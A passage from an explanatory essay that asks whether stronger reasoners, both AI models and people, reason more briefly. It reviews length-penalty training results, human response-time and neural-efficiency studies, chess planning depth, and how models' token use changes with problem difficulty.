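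The best length also depends on whether people sample one answer or take the most common of many. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer kept getting more accurate as length increased, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Suppose that with short reasoning a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With long reasoning, it gives the right answer 35% of the time and spreads the rest over many different wrong answers. A single answer is then less reliable, but the most common answer is now the right one.

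### Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for correct answers and a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model at first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens. After that, its solutions lengthened again as its performance improved further.

A plausible explanation is that the model lengthens its reasoning whenever the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Early in training, more thinking solves many more problems. Later, the model already solves most of the problems within its reach, so it gains more by cutting text it doesn't need. Once its reasoning is compact, more tokens may again improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty.

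If that is right, greater capability alone did not shorten Muse Spark's reasoning. Performance improved with longer reasoning in the first and third phases, and Meta attributes the shortening in the second to the penalty. But this is Meta's description of its own model, and it gives no token counts. Meta also doesn't describe a run without the penalty, which would show whether the reasoning would have shortened anyway.

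### Shorter reasoning without a penalty

The best recent case of a model becoming both stronger and briefer without a length penalty comes from *BoundaryEvo* (October 2026). Su, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They used 1,000 training examples over four rounds. In the last three rounds, they chose questions that Qwen3.5-4B could not yet solve but a third model could, and kept only solutions with the right final answer. The table shows results on five sets of mathematics problems before and after training.

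| Problems | Accuracy | Median reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 84.0%, then 93.3% | 36,900, then 17,400 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.8%, then 92.5% | 42,800, then 20,500 |
| HMMT 2025 | 73.8%, then 90.0% | 46,100, then 27,300 |
| HMMT 2026 | 68.9%, then 82.3% | 45,400, then 34,600 |
| ArxivMath | 25.2%, then 35.9% | 56,400, then 52,200 |

The model more than halved its median length on AIME 2026 while making fewer than half as many mistakes. A drop in long failed attempts can't fully explain the shorter median, because the original model already solved most of the problems. Median length fell less on the harder sets, and by only 7% on ArxivMath. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the median fell from 9,500 tokens to 7,100, but the 90th percentile more than doubled, from 17,400 to 36,400.

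Imitation makes the cause hard to identify. The model may have written less because it had become better at mathematics, or because it had copied a more concise style. The training limit of 40,960 tokens may also have shortened its output, since the original model often wrote much more than that on the hardest competition problems. Selecting correct solutions may have had the same effect, because a model's correct attempts at a question are often shorter than its wrong ones. Su and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causality.

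The paper also describes copies of the model trained with the same teacher on randomly chosen questions. These copies improved much less, averaging 67.7% on mathematics compared with 76.4% for the final model. The paper reports reasoning lengths only for the original and final models. If the randomly trained copies became just as brief as the final model, the teacher's style would be the likely cause of the brevity, but if they stayed wordy, the case for capability would be much stronger.

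### Text that training leaves behind

Some people argue that reinforcement learning should leave a lot of useless text in a model's reasoning. When an attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing. If a model finds the right answer and then checks it three times, training reinforces the checks even though they didn't change the answer.

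Some of this text may once have been useful. A weak model might need to write out 90 + 64 one column at a time. After more training, it may be able to do the addition without writing anything down, but it can keep writing the columns because they still appear in successful attempts.

Wu and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. The training pressure on each answer length depends on how far its success rate is above or below the average, so reward doesn't push the model towards either of two equally accurate lengths. Training favours fewer steps on long sums because every extra step risks a mistake. But a thirteenth solution to 2+3 does almost no harm, so training may never remove it.

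The results with penalties fit this argument well. Arora and Zanette removed about half the text on school problems in 100 training steps with little effect on accuracy, so ordinary training must have left much unnecessary text in place. The LeetCode run fits less well, because the answers got shorter with no penalty. The longer programs or explanations may have caused mistakes. The length could also have drifted down by chance, since an outcome reward gives no incentive to keep or remove harmless text.

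The experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base suggest that even text that lowers accuracy can remain after training. Outcome rewards alone had not shortened the model's long answers by the end of training, though these were less accurate than the shorter answers of the best penalised copy. One extra paragraph may lower the chance of success so little that training can't detect the effect from a few noisy attempts.

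### The same penalty for weak and strong models

A better test would apply the same penalty to models of different strength. The models would differ only in size, as in the fair comparison described earlier, and researchers would repeat the training with several penalties, including none.

The penalty has to be a fixed amount per token or per step. Arora and Zanette's formula compares each model with its own average, so a model that averages 20,000 tokens is penalized no more than one that averages 2,000. Nohara and colleagues used another method, ALP, on all three of their models. ALP multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on the question, so a model that solves a problem 90% of the time is penalized three times as much per token as one that solves it 30% of the time. Stronger models would come out briefer because they were penalized more. The three models Nohara and colleagues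 used also started from different kinds of training, so the results can't show how capability affects length.

The three invented reasoners used earlier to illustrate the formula for optimal length show what to expect if capability affects the best length. Without a penalty, their best lengths are 15, 8 and 4 steps, from weakest to strongest. If each step subtracts 1% of the reward for a correct answer, the best lengths fall to 10, 5 and 3, so the stronger reasoners still use fewer steps under the same penalty. If capability had no effect on the best length, models of different strength would write about the same amount under any given penalty.

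The researchers would also need to check what the penalty removed. A strong model might drop repeated checks while a weak one drops steps it needs, or the strong model might do the same steps without writing them down. Counting steps and abandoned attempts as well as tokens would help distinguish these cases.

It is also possible that models of all sizes write about the same amount without a length penalty, and that the stronger ones become much briefer with one. More capable models would then be able to leave out more without losing accuracy, but would do so only under a penalty. The evidence from training so far fits this possibility best.

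## What happens as problems get harder

A stronger reasoner can be faster than a weaker one on easy problems and slower on hard ones, so which one looks faster can depend on the problems in the test. A chess master may see a simple checkmate at once but spend half an hour on a position that a beginner gives up on after five minutes.

### Intelligence and response time

People who do well on intelligence tests tend to respond faster on simple tasks, according to a meta-analysis of 172 studies cited in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023). But the paper also reports an important exception.

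As part of the Human Connectome Project, a large brain study, 1,176 young adults took two tests of processing speed and a test of 24 pattern puzzles, which got harder from first to last and had no time limit. People with higher general intelligence did better on the speed tests but took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles (r = 0.5).

That correlation could be misleading on its own. The puzzle test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so higher scorers reached harder puzzles. Suppose everyone needs 5 seconds for each of the first twelve puzzles and 30 seconds for each of the last twelve. Ben solves only the first twelve, so his median time is 5 seconds. Ada solves all 24, so her median is 17.5 seconds, although she is just as fast as Ben on the puzzles they both solve.

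Schirner and colleagues therefore compared response times on each puzzle separately. People with higher scores gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but more slowly on the other sixteen. The problem in Ada and Ben's case can't explain this, because everyone in each comparison answered the same puzzle.

Guessing might explain part of it. The puzzles are multiple-choice, so someone who gives up on a hard one and picks an answer will sometimes be right. If lower scorers did this more often, their correct answers would include more quick guesses, making them look faster at solving the puzzles than they are. Comparing the times for wrong answers as well would help show how much guessing matters.

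A longer response time also doesn't necessarily mean more reasoning steps. Schirner and colleagues suggest that hard puzzles require people to solve several smaller problems and remember the results until they can combine them. On this view, higher scorers are slower because they wait for all the results before deciding. They could still take no more steps than someone who decides too early.

### What the brain simulations add

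To look for a mechanism, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. They used brain scans to set the connections between 379 regions, then adjusted each model until activity in its regions rose and fell together as it did in that person's brain. They connected each model to a small simulated circuit that gathers evidence and chooses between two options.

In the simulations, more synchronised activity made the circuit gather evidence for longer before deciding and make fewer mistakes. The models of people who solved more puzzles were, on average, slower and more accurate, for at least some of the pairs of regions that the researchers tried.

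This shows how a brain could trade speed for accuracy, but it doesn't explain why higher scorers were faster on easy puzzles and slower on hard ones, because people with more synchronised brain activity were slower on both. Across individuals, synchronisation was only weakly linked to puzzle times (r = 0.13, less than 2% of the variation) and had almost no correlation with general intelligence (r = 0.02). Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that their models have thousands of parameters and that many other mechanisms could fit the same data.

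### Do abler people use less of their brains?

Brain activation is a rough human counterpart to a model's total computation. According to the neural efficiency hypothesis, more intelligent people show less brain activation when they work on the same problem. The hypothesis came from Richard Haier and colleagues, who found that people who did better on a reasoning test used less energy across the brain. They later found that practice could also lower the brain's energy use.

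Later findings depend heavily on task difficulty. The review *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (Neubauer and Fink, 2009) concluded that the pattern appears mainly on tasks of low to moderate difficulty, and mostly in frontal brain areas. On very complex tasks, abler people seem to show more activation than others. Response times change in a similar way from easy to hard puzzles, although the two measures may not reflect the same thing.

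Even on fairly easy tasks, the effect doesn't always appear. Lipp, Benedek and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain*, scanned 40 adolescents while they judged whether two arrows would match after rotation. Those with higher spatial intelligence were faster and more accurate, but they did not show less activation in the areas the task engaged. With 40 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

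### Looking ahead in chess and other games

Planning in games shows more directly how far ahead people reason. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. His study, later translated as *Thought and Choice in Chess*, reported that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker experts but did not search much deeper. Many people concluded that great players see the right move without calculating further ahead than others.

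But de Groot's weaker players were still very good. In *Expert and "novice" problem solving strategies in chess*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) note that later writers often misquoted him as finding no difference between experts and novices. Bilalić and his colleagues gave one of de Groot's positions to players with a wider range of skill and found clear differences in how experts and novices searched. A comparison limited to strong players can easily miss such differences, just as a comparison of professional basketball players can make height look unimportant.

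In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Ma and colleagues studied a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model of planning to people's moves and used it to estimate how many moves ahead each person looked. Better players looked further ahead, in both laboratory data and data from a mobile game. The estimates depend on the model being roughly right, but they also checked that it could predict players' response times and eye movements.

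Better players can look further ahead without examining more positions if they discard bad moves early. Suppose a beginner considers five moves at every turn and looks three turns ahead. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 positions. An expert who considers only two moves at every turn can look six turns ahead and examine 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 positions.

This works only if the expert's judgement is good. A player who wrongly discards the best move on 10% of turns keeps the best line through all six turns only 53% of the time. With a 1% error rate, this rises to 94%. The expert's plan is longer because it looks more turns ahead, and more direct because less of the search goes into bad moves, much as skilled geometry solvers avoid dead ends. Whether it counts as shorter reasoning depends on whether we count turns ahead or positions examined.

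### Do models write more on harder problems?

Reasoning models usually write more as problems get harder. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the best length also rises with difficulty, so a well-adjusted model should do this. The technology site The Decoder ran a news report headlined *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, but the headline doesn't match the main result of the study the report describes.

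In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 1.5 to 80 billion parameters. They wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, and made 30 versions of each. The first version requires one operation, such as updating a table of numbers, and the thirtieth requires thirty. For nine of the ten models, the correlation between the version number and the average length of reasoning was at least 0.96.

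The exception was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the two smallest models. Its correlation was 0.88 overall, but only 0.15 on programming problems and −0.35 on language problems, where it tended to write more on the simpler versions. The other model of the same size had a correlation of 0.65 on language problems, so size alone doesn't explain the negative correlation.

Training can largely remove it. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on a larger model's solutions, chosen so that the solution to two joined questions was about as long as the solutions to the separate questions combined. The correlation on programming problems rose from 0.15 to 0.91, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions from the same larger model raised accuracy only to 49.3%. Learning to adjust its effort seems to have made the model more capable, although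 the chosen solutions may have been better in other ways.

The correlations don't show whether each model wrote the right amount. A model that writes 5,000 tokens on the simplest version and adds 10 for each harder version would have a perfect correlation, even if the simplest version needed only 50 tokens. The correlations also don't separate stronger models from weaker ones above the smallest size, since those of the 7-billion-parameter models were about as high as that of the 80-billion-parameter model.

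The models did much worse when the researchers combined two unrelated mathematics questions. A model that matches its effort to the work should use about as many tokens on the pair as on the two questions separately. The models' token counts differed from that total by 32% to 53% on average, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones.

The news headline seems to come mainly from one example. DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add some numbers and then square the result, and it was 12.5 percentage points less accurate on the simpler question. If the researchers sampled eight answers to each question, as they did in their main tests, that difference in accuracy is one answer out of eight.

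### Harder puzzles for stronger models

Berdoz and colleagues tested four models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows accuracy and average tokens at three of the levels.

| Model | Easiest level | Third level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0.0%, 36,787 |
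| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,602 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5%, 10,257 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0.0%, 23,609 |

All four models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but their accuracy still collapsed at the hardest level. GPT-5 solved only six of the 105 hardest puzzles. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level and also wrote the least. This fits the claim that stronger reasoners are briefer, but when Schirner and colleagues tested people, higher scorers took longer on most of the puzzles. However, they timed only correct answers, while the model averages include failed attempts, which can make weaker models look wordier.

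### The dispute over models that write less

Some models write less once a problem is too hard for them to solve. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that get harder with more pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need at least 255.

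At first the models wrote more as the researchers added pieces. Near the point where accuracy fell to almost zero, they started to write less, usually while still well below their maximum output length. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple took this as a sign of a basic limit on how well reasoning models can use extra computation.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the experiment's puzzles had no solution. In one kind, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. A good reasoner should recognise that and stop, so a short response to such a puzzle may show skill.

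Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short even when they understand the method. In a few trials, he asked several models for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. He estimated ten tokens per move, so writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000 tokens. The program is much shorter because it contains only the general rule, which a computer then uses to generate the moves. Writing it shows that a model knows the rule, but not that it can apply the rule thousands of times without a mistake.

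In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and defended their main result. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move. The models also failed on river crossings with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

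Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. It still began to fail at around eight disks, and used fewer tokens per request as it did. So the length of the list can't be the whole explanation. But failure doesn't always come with less effort. When two copies of the model worked together, they kept using many tokens even when they failed, because they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

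On solvable river crossings, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat and used few tokens. It struggled most and wrote the most on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. A puzzle can therefore get much larger without getting harder, and the drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues found may not appear on other hard problems.

Su and colleagues also found that response length no longer reliably rises with difficulty on questions that a model can't solve. They compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, on competition mathematics. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that both models always got right, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR always got right. It averaged 6,646 tokens on questions that it sometimes solved but R1-Distill never did, and 5,846 on questions that neither ever solved. The last group is presumably the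 hardest, yet DeepScaleR used fewer tokens on it than on the group before. However, responses were capped at about 8,000 tokens, so the averages for the hardest questions may have been higher without the cap.

### Human time and model tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of tokens reasoning models used with the time people took on seven kinds of reasoning task. Problems that took people longer generally took models more tokens. The same was true of whole tasks. Arithmetic took little time and few tokens, while visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples took much more of both.

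Question length can account for part of such a correlation, because long questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested how people and models find the best explanation for something. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. After the researchers controlled for question length, the correlation between human time and model tokens was still clear for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

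Model effort doesn't match human effort on every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared responses to 50 made-up words and found no general relationship between human time and model tokens, although o4-mini used more tokens on the words that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's reasoning budget doesn't change how well its effort matches people's.

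Even when the same problems take both people and models longer, the two may respond to difficulty differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed part of de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

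Some people seem to have failed because they gave up. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the puzzle grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models appear to have kept trying without making progress. Their failed attempts contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful ones, even when the attempts were of similar length.

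The human and model data both have limits. Wang could not identify individual people in the data, so the longer attempts may have succeeded because more capable people were more willing to persist. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison on a given puzzle is between different models. But when Hassid and colleagues had single models make repeated attempts, the longer ones also failed more often. The pattern was similar on a test of intuitive reasoning and less clear on a test of relations between things, where each model made only five to eight mistakes.

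### Fitting effort to the problem

These results suggest that stronger reasoners may be better at matching their effort to the problem, rather than always briefer. A strong reasoner would put little effort into problems that are easy or that it can't solve, and more into hard problems it can solve.

A simple rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a solver keeps working on a problem only if the chance of solving it in the next minute is at least 5%. The table shows an invented example in which that chance stays the same from one minute to the next.

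| Problem | Weak solver's chance per minute | Weak solver's average time | Strong solver's chance per minute | Strong solver's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 2.5 minutes | 80% | 1.25 minutes |
| Hard | 2% | gives up at once | 20% | 5 minutes |
| Out of reach | 0% | gives up at once | 1% | gives up at once |

Both solvers follow the same rule, but the strong one takes half as long as the weak one on the easy problem and much longer on the hard one. If the weak solver guesses after giving up, some guesses will be right, and the times for correct answers will look like those in Schirner and colleagues' study.

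The rule works only if a solver can judge its own chances, and current models seem to be poor at this. They keep checking their answer to 2+3 after reaching it, and they often write the most on attempts that fail. Higher-scoring people were slower than lower-scoring people on hard puzzles, while GPT-5 wrote less than weaker models. This could be because weaker people give up on hard problems while weaker models keep going.

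Researchers could test the claim on models by comparing a strong and a weak model on problems that both nearly always solve. If the claim is right, the strong model should write less. On problems that only the strong model can solve, the weak model has no correct answers to measure, so researchers would instead compare the strong model's output across problems. It should write more on these problems than on easy ones or ones it never solves. Researchers would need to exclude problems with no solution or analyse them separately, because proving that a puzzle is impossible can also take a lot of reasoning.
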